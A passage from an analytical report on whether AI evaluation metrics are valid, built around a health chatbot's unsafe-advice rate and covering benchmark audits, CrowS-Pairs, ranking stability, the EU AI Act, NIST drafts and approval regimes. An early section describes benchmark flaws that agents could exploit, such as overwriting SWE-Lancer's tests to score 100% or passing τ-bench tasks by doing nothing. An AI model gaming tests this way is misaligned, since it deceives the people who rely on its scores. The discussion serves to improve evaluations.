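The checklist has three parts. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Developers should, for example, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, clear leftover data between tasks, and prove that each task is solvable by writing a program that solves it. *Outcome validity* means that a pass indicates the agent succeeded. A scorer that searches a reply for the right phrase should check for a "not" in front of it, and should not reward an agent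 for listing every possible answer. The third part covers reporting, including whether the developers disclose known flaws and compare results with simple baselines.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Zhu and colleagues then ran experiments to measure the effect of individual faults.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
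|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | An agent passes some tasks by doing nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance software work | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | Correctness overestimated by 31 points |
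| WebArena, using websites | The scoring ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty answers | Performance overestimated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's performance underestimated by 28 points |

The τ-bench fault comes from tasks that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these tasks, the benchmark checks whether the booking database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes without reading the ticket rules. These tasks make up 38% of the airline set, which is more than the 35% that an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, had resolved.

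The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures in the table show what an agent could score by exploiting the fault. They don't measure how much published scores were inflated, since most tested agents were presumably trying to do the tasks. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from the work of real agents, so they are better evidence that reported results were wrong. But the KernelBench figure is based on code from a single earlier project, and other agents' code might have failed less often.

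Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one type of attack, the agent sends a database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is right, and then times the response. The benchmark counted this attack as successful if the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never carried it out. The repairs reduced the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points. That error made agents look more dangerous than they were, whereas the same kind of error in the unsafe-advice rate would make a chatbot look safer.

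The health company can repeat the simplest of these experiments in an afternoon by testing a "chatbot" that sends a blank reply to every message. A grader looking for harmful advice would find none, so the blank chatbot would probably score better than the real one. But in the 100 crisis conversations, silence could be among the worst replies. If the blank chatbot passed those too, the company would know that its scoring rules do not penalize failing to help.

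### CrowS-Pairs

Faults in a social bias benchmark are harder to demonstrate than a bug. CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia, Vania and colleagues published in 2020, is meant to measure whether a language model is biased toward stereotypes. It consists of 1,508 pairs of English sentences written by crowdworkers. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other is almost the same but usually names a different group. For example, one pair attributes alcoholism to people who live in trailers and then to people who live in mansions.

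The benchmark was built for masked language models, such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words around it. The evaluator hides each word that the two sentences share, one at a time, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words:

sentence score = Σ log P(shared word | rest of the sentence)

The sum leaves out the words for the groups, so that a sentence does not score higher just because its word, such as "mansions" or "trailers", is more common than the other. The metric is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence has the higher score. A model with no preference should get 50%, and BERT got 60.5%. With 1,508 pairs, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so chance does not explain BERT's result.

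*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks (CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, WinoBias and Winogender) as measurements of a construct, stereotyping. It checked whether each pair of test sentences contained a meaningful stereotype and whether the contrast between the sentences isolated it, and it compiled an inventory of the faults. Some sentences expressed no recognisable stereotype. Other pairs compared groups that were not true alternatives, changed more than the group, or contained grammar or spelling mistakes. The share of tests free of all these faults ranged from 0% to 58% across the benchmarks.

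Faults on that scale make a score nearly impossible to interpret. Suppose that 40% of a benchmark's pairs are sound and a model scores 60.5%. If the model chooses at random on the faulty pairs, it must choose the stereotyping sentence in about 76% of the sound ones, which is a strong bias. But a model with no bias would get the same score if it chose the stereotyping sentence in 67.5% of the faulty pairs for some other reason, such as better grammar.

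CrowS-Pairs' developers later added a warning to the dataset's page that its problems may make it a poor indicator of social bias. In November 2026 NIST still listed the benchmark in its online catalogue, under fairness, as one that "measures stereotypical preferences across sentence pairs". The entry cites the 2020 paper but no criticism of it. The description also doesn't mention that the benchmark was designed for masked models, whereas most of today's chatbots work by predicting the next word.

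### When papers leave out good work

Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by what their papers report, so they may have missed careful work that went undescribed, such as statistical tests that a team ran but left out for lack of space. When a paper doesn't justify its benchmark, readers cannot tell whether the benchmark is valid, but that does not show it is invalid. For example, Bean and colleagues note that GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, was published without an error analysis, and they recommend adding a set of secret questions. They still consider it generally valid for the mathematics it covers.

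The same objection applies to *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), which scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria using only material that the developers had published. A benchmark earned 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, and 5 for mentioning it without meeting it. *BetterBench* is most useful on practical matters that the other audits mostly leave aside, such as whether the scoring code works, whether anyone maintains it, and whether users can report errors. Most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate.

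But Reuel and colleagues left out some criteria that outsiders cannot easily check, including whether a developer could raise the score without improving the capability. A well-documented benchmark could score well on their scale even if its tests can be overwritten, as SWE-Lancer's can. CrowS-Pairs would also do reasonably well on a documentation checklist, because its paper explains both the metric and what the benchmark is meant to measure, and the developers had other crowdworkers check the pairs. So audits of documentation can be too lenient as well as too harsh.

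Zhu and colleagues' results are much less open to this objection because they come from running the benchmarks. The ten they examined were popular and open to inspection, yet eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation. There is little reason to expect an obscure metric with no published checks to be better. Competition among developers also rewards record scores more than patient validation, so when validation goes unreported, it is more often because nobody did it than because somebody forgot to mention it.

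For the health company, an undocumented benchmark is best treated as untested, and a first test takes little work. If 10% of the items are faulty, a clinician who can recognise the faults and reads 50 randomly chosen items has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one.

### Rankings and pass marks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the case against benchmarks but defends using them to rank models. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which shares its title with his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), argues that absolute scores seldom carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the order of the models often does.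 Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

The best evidence comes from image recognition, where the benchmark ImageNet dominated research in the 2010s. *ImageNot* (2024) describes a dataset that is the same size as ImageNet but drastically different in other ways. The main types of model developed for ImageNet ranked in the same order on both datasets. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo cites an experiment in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet using the original method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models barely changed.

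Even for images, gains on a benchmark do not always carry over to real-world data. Researchers tested ImageNet models on six real-world collections, including photographs of diseased leaves and wild animals, and found that later improvements on ImageNet had brought little or no progress on four of them.

Rankings of language models are less reliable, as Hardt acknowledges in the essay. Evaluators don't control what a model saw in training, so a worse model may rank higher because its developers trained it on similar questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they are meant to measure similar skills. They propose giving every model the same extra training on the benchmark's task before testing it, which brings the rankings closer together. This may suit a researcher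 who wants to know which model has the most potential, but it would not suit the health company, because its patients will use the chatbot without the extra training.

Rankings that combine several tasks have a further weakness, which Hardt's essay traces to the theory of voting. Suppose two chatbots take three safety tests, and the evaluator ranks them by their average position:

| | Doses | Drug interactions | Crises | Average position |
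|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 1.33 |
| Chatbot B | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1.67 |

A is ahead until two weak chatbots join. Both lose to A and B on doses and interactions but beat A on crises. A now ranks first on doses and interactions and fourth on crises, an average of 2.00, while B's positions are unchanged. B therefore leads, although neither A nor B has changed and no one would consider using the newcomers. Hardt writes that a wider variety of tasks necessarily makes a combined ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes like this. An overall trustworthiness score needs a wide variety of tasks, so a leaderboard based on such a score would be especially sensitive to such changes.

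Scoring faults can also affect rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that better tests would change 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark.

However, even a perfectly stable ranking would not justify a pass mark. Say that three chatbots have unsafe-advice rates of 4%, 7% and 12% on one set of scenarios and 9%, 14% and 21% on a harder set. The order is the same, but with a limit of 10%, two chatbots pass the first test and only one passes the second. The ranking does not show which set is closer to what patients will ask. A pass mark depends on the absolute level of a score, which Hardt says does not replicate.

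Koyejo makes the same distinction between a compass, which developers use to check whether they are moving in the right direction, and a certificate, which is used to show someone else that a system is ready. A developer who misreads a compass usually wastes a training run and can recover, but when a certificate is wrong, the harm usually falls on users who had no part in the measurement. Koyejo also warns that a compass can't be assumed to be reliable, since gaming and specialised training can upset rankings too. On this view, which seems right, Hardt is mostly defending one use of a number and the critics are mostly attacking another. Hardt's argument supports using the unsafe-advice rate to choose between two drafts of the chatbot, if the company has checked that their order holds on new scenarios, but it doesn't support releasing the better draft.

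The company could set a usable pass mark by comparing the chatbot with a system that has a known record. For example, if an earlier version had served patients for a year, and clinicians who followed up a sample of its users found the rate of harm acceptable, the company could require a new version to do at least as well on the same scenarios. The follow-up would provide the judgement that this level is safe enough, so the test would only have to rank two similar systems correctly. Nurses on an advice line would be a riskier reference point, because a test can be easier for a machine than for a person for reasons unrelated to safety. Hardt's essay singles out comparisons between humans and machines as especially misleading. A first release has no earlier version to compare with, so the company would have to defend the level of the score itself.

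## What laws and standards ask of a metric

None of the main laws or standards specifies an acceptable score that a company could cite to defend its own. Some require a company only to name its metric, while others call for evidence that the metric measures what it is supposed to.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding accuracy rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for certain listed uses, such as education and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need a third-party safety check under EU law. The health chatbot would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs such a check. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect software for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, to qualify this way.

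Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the developer, must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. So the chatbot's maker could not measure the unsafe-advice rate first and then set a limit just above it.

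In its request for technical standards, the European Commission defines "accuracy" broadly, as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for rather than the share of answers it gets right. The unsafe-advice rate could therefore be one of the chatbot's accuracy metrics.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the provider's technical documentation to include the metrics, the expected overall accuracy, the accuracy for particular groups of people, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system. That explanation is the closest the Act comes to requiring a provider to validate a metric, but Annex IV does not specify what evidence should support it.

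Most providers assess their own compliance, but an independent "notified body" assesses medical devices. National authorities can fine providers up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since the summer, postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The regulation also lets the Commission limit some requirements for products whose safety laws already give equivalent protection, so the rules for a medical chatbot could still change.

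The missing standards matter because a provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. The one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being drafted in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to include guidance on selecting, measuring and documenting metrics, but to leave acceptable error rates to providers. This is plausible because a single standard has to cover uses as different as exam marking and skin cancer detection.

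Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies. Recital 74 of the EU AI Act suggests working with metrology authorities, which are responsible for measurement science, and refers to EU directives on weighing and measuring instruments. EU law sets the largest permissible error for a shop's scales, but nobody has set one for a metric like the unsafe-advice rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether the Commission's benchmarks were being developed.

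### Four choices in "an appropriate level of accuracy"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a provider must make four choices before calling a system accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result to accept. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a value judgement implemented as a technical setting.

Their example is a melanoma app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program which never detected it could score about as well. To see how much the choice of metric matters, suppose three detectors each examine 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas:

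| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 500 | 40 |
| Accuracy (share of correct answers) | **99.8%** | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | no alarms | 3% | 23% |
| F2 score | 0 | 0.15 | **0.45** |
| Harm, if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms | 2,000 | **700** | 840 |

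Each detector has the best score on one of the three summary measures (in bold). Detector A has the highest accuracy because accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a needless appointment. The harm score in the last row uses an explicit weight instead. B beats C on this score only if a missed melanoma is more than about 77 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone has to choose that weight, and some philosophers deny that any weight can justify trading a death against a health service's convenience.

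The F2 score shows why balancing is a separate problem. It belongs to a family of scores that combine precision and recall:

F = (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall ÷ (*β*² × precision + recall)

A higher *β* gives recall more influence, and F2 uses *β* = 2. A developer who considers missing a cancer much worse than a false alarm might choose F2, yet F2 scores C well above B. B overtakes C only when *β* exceeds about 6.6. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the effect of *β* is not linear, so even a developer who knows the right priorities may struggle to choose a *β* that reflects them, and an outside auditor would find it harder still to infer those priorities from the score. They recommend reporting recall and precision separately. This makes the balance easier to see, but the developer still has to decide how much of each is enough.

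The third choice is how to build the test set and estimate uncertainty. Developers usually try to give the test set the same mix of people as the population, but matching one characteristic at a time is not enough. A test set can have the right shares of women and black patients but include no black women. Developers also have to decide whether to keep all of a patient's photographs in the same set, either training or test. Doing so gives a better idea of how the detector will do on new patients, but makes it harder to balance image features, such as the camera used.

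The last step is acceptance, which depends on what the detector is for. A detector that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should arguably outperform the dermatologist, whereas one that supports a family doctor may be useful at a lower level of performance. The provider also has to decide whether to compare the detector with an average doctor or the best one, and how to handle uncertainty. For example, the chatbot's corrected unsafe-advice rate was 8.6%, with a margin of about 8 percentage points. If the company's limit were 10%, the estimate would pass but the top of the interval would fail, and Article 15 does not specify which one counts.

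The paper is a legal and technical analysis and has no data on how providers make these choices. Its example, a melanoma detector, is also an easier case than the chatbot because the detector's answers can be compared with labels that people accept as a gold standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say this simplifies their analysis. For the chatbot, clinicians first have to agree on what unsafe advice is, so a company could make all four choices carefully and still count the wrong thing.

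### General-purpose models

The chatbot probably runs on another company's general-purpose language model, and that company has separate duties under the Act. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate their models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Annex XI requires these providers to document their evaluation strategies, including the criteria, the metrics and how they identify limitations.

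The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter commits signatories to evaluations with internal validity (the result is sound within the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (repeating the evaluation with the same data, code and settings gives a consistent result).

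This is a much stricter requirement than naming a metric. If developers had applied the external validity requirement to biology benchmarks, for example, they would have had to ask whether a high score predicts what novices can do in a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues casts doubt on that. However, the three qualities do not include construct validity. A carefully controlled, reproducible test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests might predict refusals in real use very well. It would still measure safety poorly if the model's main fault was giving bad advice in response to innocent questions.

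The Commission can also test these models itself or appoint independent experts to do it, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 governs these evaluations. If the Commission and a developer measure the same risk differently and get different results, the validity of their metrics could become a legal question.

### The American drafts

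The United States has no comparable federal law, and NIST's texts on measurement, including the Measure function of its risk framework, are voluntary. NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the most detailed of these on benchmarks. NIST released a first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. At the start of December, the NIST AI centre's news list still included no final version.

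The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft asks evaluators to state the construct and the intended use, and to explain whether a benchmark measures the construct directly or serves as a proxy. Evaluators of the chatbot would have to label a medical exam score as a proxy. The draft also recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual test items, which would let readers look for faults that an average hides.

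The Princeton University researchers who called for repeated runs also asked NIST, in the same comment, to have evaluators measure an agent's robustness, whether it can predict its own failures, and how severe those failures are. This would widen the draft's scope, which NIST had limited mainly to capability, but NIST already treats reliability as fundamental in its risk framework.

The same comment reports that some answer keys in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench were wrong, so an agent that solved a task and was confident about it could be marked as overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. A new reliability metric can therefore inherit the faults of the benchmark it is computed on, and sometimes magnify them.

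Civil rights groups made a different criticism in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which the National Fair Housing Alliance wrote with 17 other organisations. The Alliance had first used the draft guidance to test language models that recommended homes to buyers. It was looking for racial steering, in which buyers hear about different neighbourhoods depending on their race. The Alliance concluded that the most consequential decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure, and that an evaluator could follow the guidance well and still miss discrimination.

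The groups therefore want NIST to recommend tests for disparate treatment (different answers to requests that are identical except for a protected characteristic) and disparate impact (worse outcomes for a protected group), and to involve legal and compliance staff in the design. They also report that people who read the raw data found invented information and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The letter gives no count of these failures, so it is evidence that automated scoring can miss them but not of how often it does.

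In their comments, the Princeton researchers mostly want NIST to improve a general method, whereas the civil rights groups want it to name particular harms that evaluators must look for. The second request is harder to fit into a guide meant for every use of language models. But if the guide leaves the choice of construct entirely to evaluators, it can't prevent them from choosing a convenient one.

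### A standard on testing, still in outline

NIST is also preparing a proposal for an international standard on TEVV. NIST's *Outline* (2025) warns against operationalising a concept too narrowly. If an organisation defined an AI system's security as the security of the model alone, its findings would not reflect the system's security, because they would leave out areas such as infrastructure. The chatbot's maker would make the same mistake if it tested only the language model and not the database in which the chatbot looks up doses.

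According to the outline, simplifying a concept may also make a measurement more reliable but less valid, as with the grader that looked only for a recommendation to see a doctor. Sometimes it may be better to leave a concept such as user satisfaction abstract and ask users about it in a survey. NIST accepts that some objectives, including heavily debated ethical ones, may never be fully testable.

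The outline's documentation requirements are more demanding than those in Annex IV of the AI Act. Under the outline, evaluators should show how they defined, operationalised and measured each characteristic. They should also report what they could not measure, how accurate and generalisable the results are, and why they made their main choices. Such a report on the chatbot would show that only 20 of the 400 conversations tested for dangerous combinations of medicines.

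Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, asked NIST to include construct validity, internal consistency (whether items meant to measure the same thing agree) and test–retest reliability in the standard. NIST had already planned to define validity and reliability, but its outline listed their specific types only as a possible addition. The outline's security example is a failure of construct validity, so it would be odd to omit the term from the finished standard.

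The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, argued that general-purpose models need separate guidance. Evaluators can specify in advance what to test in a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, because its risks are fairly well understood, but they can't do this for a model that can perform a very wide range of tasks. The Forum proposed basing the guidance on its own technical reports. That would give developers considerable influence over how others judge their models, but the difficulty of specifying tests in advance remains no matter who writes the guidance.

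The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish clearly between models and systems, which would help evaluators avoid the mistake in the security example. It wants many risk evaluations to change what they measure to marginal risk, the risk that an AI system adds to what people can already do with other tools. The chatbot's maker would then compare the chatbot's unsafe-advice rate with the rate for people who search the web. This comparison is informative, but a chatbot that is no more dangerous than a web search may still be too dangerous to present as a source of medical advice.

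Progress has been slow. NIST planned to turn the outline into a full draft and submit it to the American committee that takes part in AI work at ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. Members of those bodies could then change or reject it. On 30 July 2026, the NIST project page still had only the outline, although a companion draft on documenting models and datasets had come out that month. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, describes NIST as still working on the text.

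A separate NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, is further along. Corporate Compliance Insights lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. An organisation therefore sets its objectives before choosing measurements, and must finish by questioning what the results mean.

### International standards

The best-known international standard on AI, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. An organisation that follows it must decide what to monitor and measure, and must choose its own methods for getting valid results. Auditors can certify that the organisation's management system complies with the standard, but this does not show that any particular metric works.

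ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, is much more mathematical. It covers ways to measure the performance of classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. The chatbot's grader is a classifier, so the company could use the specification to calculate and report the grader's error rates in a standard way. The company could not tell from those rates whether the clinicians' labels, which it treats as correct, capture real harm to patients.

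Software testing standards come closer to requiring companies to justify their choice of metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 report on testing AI-based systems, calls for a justification based on the model's risks. The ISO/IEC 42119 series now develops this work specifically for AI, with an overview of AI testing and further parts planned on subjects such as verification, validation and red teaming. A risk-based justification would favour the unsafe-advice rate over a politeness score, for instance, because bad advice can injure people, but it would not show that the rate measures bad advice correctly. ISO/IEC 17025 sets a stricter rule for testing laboratories, which must validate the methods they develop themselves.

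### Where the texts ask for evidence

| Text | Legal force | What it asks about the metric | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 and Annex IV | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Its name, the level reached and why it is appropriate | A description, with no set evidence |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties | Rigorous evaluation of models with systemic risk | Internal and external validity, and reproducibility |
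| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, first draft | The construct, and whether the benchmark is a proxy | An explanation of how the benchmark relates to the construct |
| NIST's TEVV outline | Voluntary, no full draft | How evaluators defined and operationalised it | Validity and reliability, in detail still to be written |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, open to certification | A method that gives valid results | Left to the organisation |
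| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Voluntary | Correct calculation and reporting | None that the labels reflect the construct |

The most detailed texts on validity are mostly voluntary or unfinished, while the binding rules for high-risk systems can be met on paper with a named metric, a number and a paragraph of reasons. One practical reason is that an authority can easily check whether a document contains a description, but few people have the expertise in both measurement and the subject needed to judge whether it is right. A detailed legal test written today might also lock in methods that researchers are still correcting, such as using one set of grader error rates for every version of a system.

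The gap may be narrower in practice for products that go to a notified body, whose assessors can demand further evidence or tests if the documentation does not let them judge compliance. If a provider reported an unsafe-advice rate of 8.6%, they could ask for the clinicians' labels, the margin of error and the results of tests with planted faults. A provider that assesses itself has no outside assessor to request this evidence before release.

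## Documenting the evidence and approving the metric

A company that assesses its own chatbot can still present its evidence as an outside assessor would want to see it. The health company now has a definition of harmful advice, 400 graded conversations, 200 conversations labelled by clinicians and several margins of error. It still needs someone to write down which uses of the unsafe-advice rate this evidence supports, and someone to decide from that account which uses to allow.

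### Writing out the argument

Educational testing uses a validity argument for this. Michael Kane set out the method most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Whoever proposes a score first writes out every inference that leads from the observations to the decision, with the assumptions behind each. Someone then checks whether the chain of inferences is complete and whether the evidence makes each assumption plausible.

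Kane took the structure of a single inference from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. An inference starts from a fact, such as 64 flagged conversations out of 400, and reaches a claim through a warrant, a general rule that permits the step. For the chatbot, the warrant might be that the grader flags the conversations that clinicians would call unsafe. A warrant needs backing, such as the clinicians' labels. It also has exceptions, such as false alarms. People who want a metric approved are unlikely to volunteer these exceptions unless the format includes a space for them.

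Most interpretations of a score need four inferences:

| Inference | Claim for the chatbot | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The share of conversations flagged reflects the share that are unsafe | Clinicians' labels for 200 conversations | The grader wrongly flags about 10% of safe conversations |
| Generalisation | Other scenarios of the same kinds would give a similar result | A margin of error that allows for clustering | There are only 40 scenarios, and the testers chose them |
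| Extrapolation | The result reflects the harmful advice that real patients would get | A check of each conversation against the definition of harmful advice | The testers only pretend to be patients |
| Decision | The result is a good enough reason to act | Clinicians' view of how much risk is acceptable | Engineers could lower the rate by making the chatbot refuse more often |

Evidence for one inference does not support the others. A reviewer who is 90% confident in each of the four inferences can be at most 90% confident that they all hold, and should be only 60% confident if no two would fail in the same circumstances. Bean and colleagues found in their audit that developers of published benchmarks often provide little evidence for extrapolation.

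Kane's method also helps with the dispute between Cizek and Shepard over whether validity includes the use of a score. In his method, the decision to act on a score is a separate inference, so evidence about what the score means is not enough to justify it, but readers see the evidence for both in the same argument. A modest claim needs less evidence because it assumes less, which gives the company a reason to request approval for one narrow use at a time.

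However, the method doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and the proposer can write an argument that is too easy to support. If the company defined unsafe advice as "advice that the grader flags", the scoring inference would hold by definition, but the score would be useless because it wouldn't measure whether the advice was actually unsafe. Someone other than the proposer should therefore write the column of doubts, and someone with the authority to reject the metric should read it.

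### Four approval systems

Testing laboratories, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US Defense Department and banks all have procedures for approving a method, tool or model before anyone relies on it.

| System | Who decides | Main evidence | Scope of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory methods | The laboratory, which an outside accreditation body inspects | Bias, precision and robustness, and comparisons with other methods or laboratories | The uses for which the laboratory validated the method |
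| FDA qualification of tools | The FDA | Results compared with criteria that the tool's developer proposed in advance | One context of use, for any manufacturer |
| Defence simulations | The authority responsible for the work that the simulation will support | Checks against the specification and the real world | One specific purpose |
| Bank models | The bank, after challenge by objective experts | Soundness of the design, and comparison with real outcomes | The model's intended use at that bank |

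None of the four approves a tool for use in general, and each asks for more evidence when a mistake would matter more.

Under clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that uses a standard method for measuring lead in drinking water only has to verify that it can perform the method properly. If it invents a method, modifies one or uses one outside its intended scope, it must validate that method. It can do so by measuring samples with a known lead content, varying the conditions, or comparing its results with those of other laboratories. It must keep the results with a statement that the method is fit for its intended use, and if it later changes the method, it must check whether the validation still holds.

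The unsafe-advice rate is like a method that a laboratory invented, and the health company can adapt most of these techniques. But it can't buy conversations with a certified share of unsafe advice the way a chemist can buy water with a certified lead content. The closest substitutes are clinicians' labels and planted faults, and labels vary much more between clinicians than lead content does between certified water samples.

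The FDA's programme covers tools for evaluating medical devices, such as patient questionnaires, computer simulations and artificial tissue for testing scanners. The FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) explains that a developer first submits a proposal with the tool's context of use, a plan for collecting evidence, and the criteria the results must meet. If the FDA accepts the proposal, the developer collects the evidence, which may cover construct and external validity. The FDA then decides whether the tool meets the criteria and whether its advantages outweigh its limitations. If the tool falls short, the FDA can refuse to qualify it or recommend a different context of use. For each tool it qualifies, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence and the limitations.

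The FDA distinguishes an instrument, such as a blood pressure gauge, from what it measures, in this case blood pressure. For such tests, it looks for evidence that the quantity is relevant to the intended use and that the instrument measures it accurately. It also wants developers to make clear that qualifying a tool does not clear it for treating or diagnosing patients. The health company needs a similar warning, because employees could easily take "we have approved the safety metric" to mean that the chatbot is safe.

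The company can copy the FDA's practice of setting the criteria before collecting evidence, and its option of narrowing a tool's use instead of rejecting the tool. The programme's main benefit would be harder to copy. Once the FDA has qualified a tool, it accepts results from any manufacturer who uses it in the same context, without new proof that the tool is suitable. That works for artificial tissue, which stays the same whichever scanner is used. But a language model used as a grader can have different error rates for different chatbots, as Fiedler found, so each new chatbot needs at least a partial check.

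The Defense Department accredits simulations under its Instruction 5000.61. Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation and its data are acceptable for a specific purpose, so a flight simulator could be accredited for training pilots but not for predicting whether an aircraft would survive an attack. A military standard, MIL-STD-3022, provides templates for the plans and reports that support the decision. Waiting for an adequate simulation can cause long delays. The final operational tests of the F-35 fighter ran years late, largely because the simulator they depended on was not ready.

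Letting the people who will rely on the results make the decision also makes sense for AI, since they know which errors would hurt them. But the chatbot's testers depend more on trials with people, because they have no equations for how a frightened patient writes, whereas the developers of a flight simulator can check it against physics and real flights.

### Independent validation in banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, which borrowers will default. For 15 years, the main American guidance on checking these models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. Writers on AI governance still often cite it, but the Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2.

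The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. The experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank needs to use a model sooner, the Federal Reserve suggests telling those affected about its limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. It also warns that an accurate model can be high-risk if people misuse it.

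The guidance is voluntary, and the regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. It excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple arithmetic. If a bank built an unsafe-advice rate for its own chatbot, the guidance would cover neither the language model that labels the conversations nor the arithmetic that turns its labels into a rate. The regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

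The same office, the OCC, has since published *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new term for AI and announces a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of the technology. In the framework, OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation, even if the technology is simple. For example, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. But the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework does not create supervisory expectations for banks. AI evaluators can therefore borrow the idea of effective challenge from banking, but they can't cite a banking rule that requires it for a language model.

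Banks can also compare their predictions with what happened, because they find out when a borrower defaults. The health company lacks this advantage, because a patient who takes a harmful dose from its chatbot may never tell the company.

### What an approval record contains

Whoever approves a metric needs to leave a record that someone else can check. Drawing on these systems, a record for an AI metric should have eight entries:

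- Construct: the definition of the property, including what it leaves out.
- Context of use: the systems, scenarios and decisions for which people may use the metric, and the uses that the approver refused.
- Version: the exact scenarios, grader, instructions, settings and formula.
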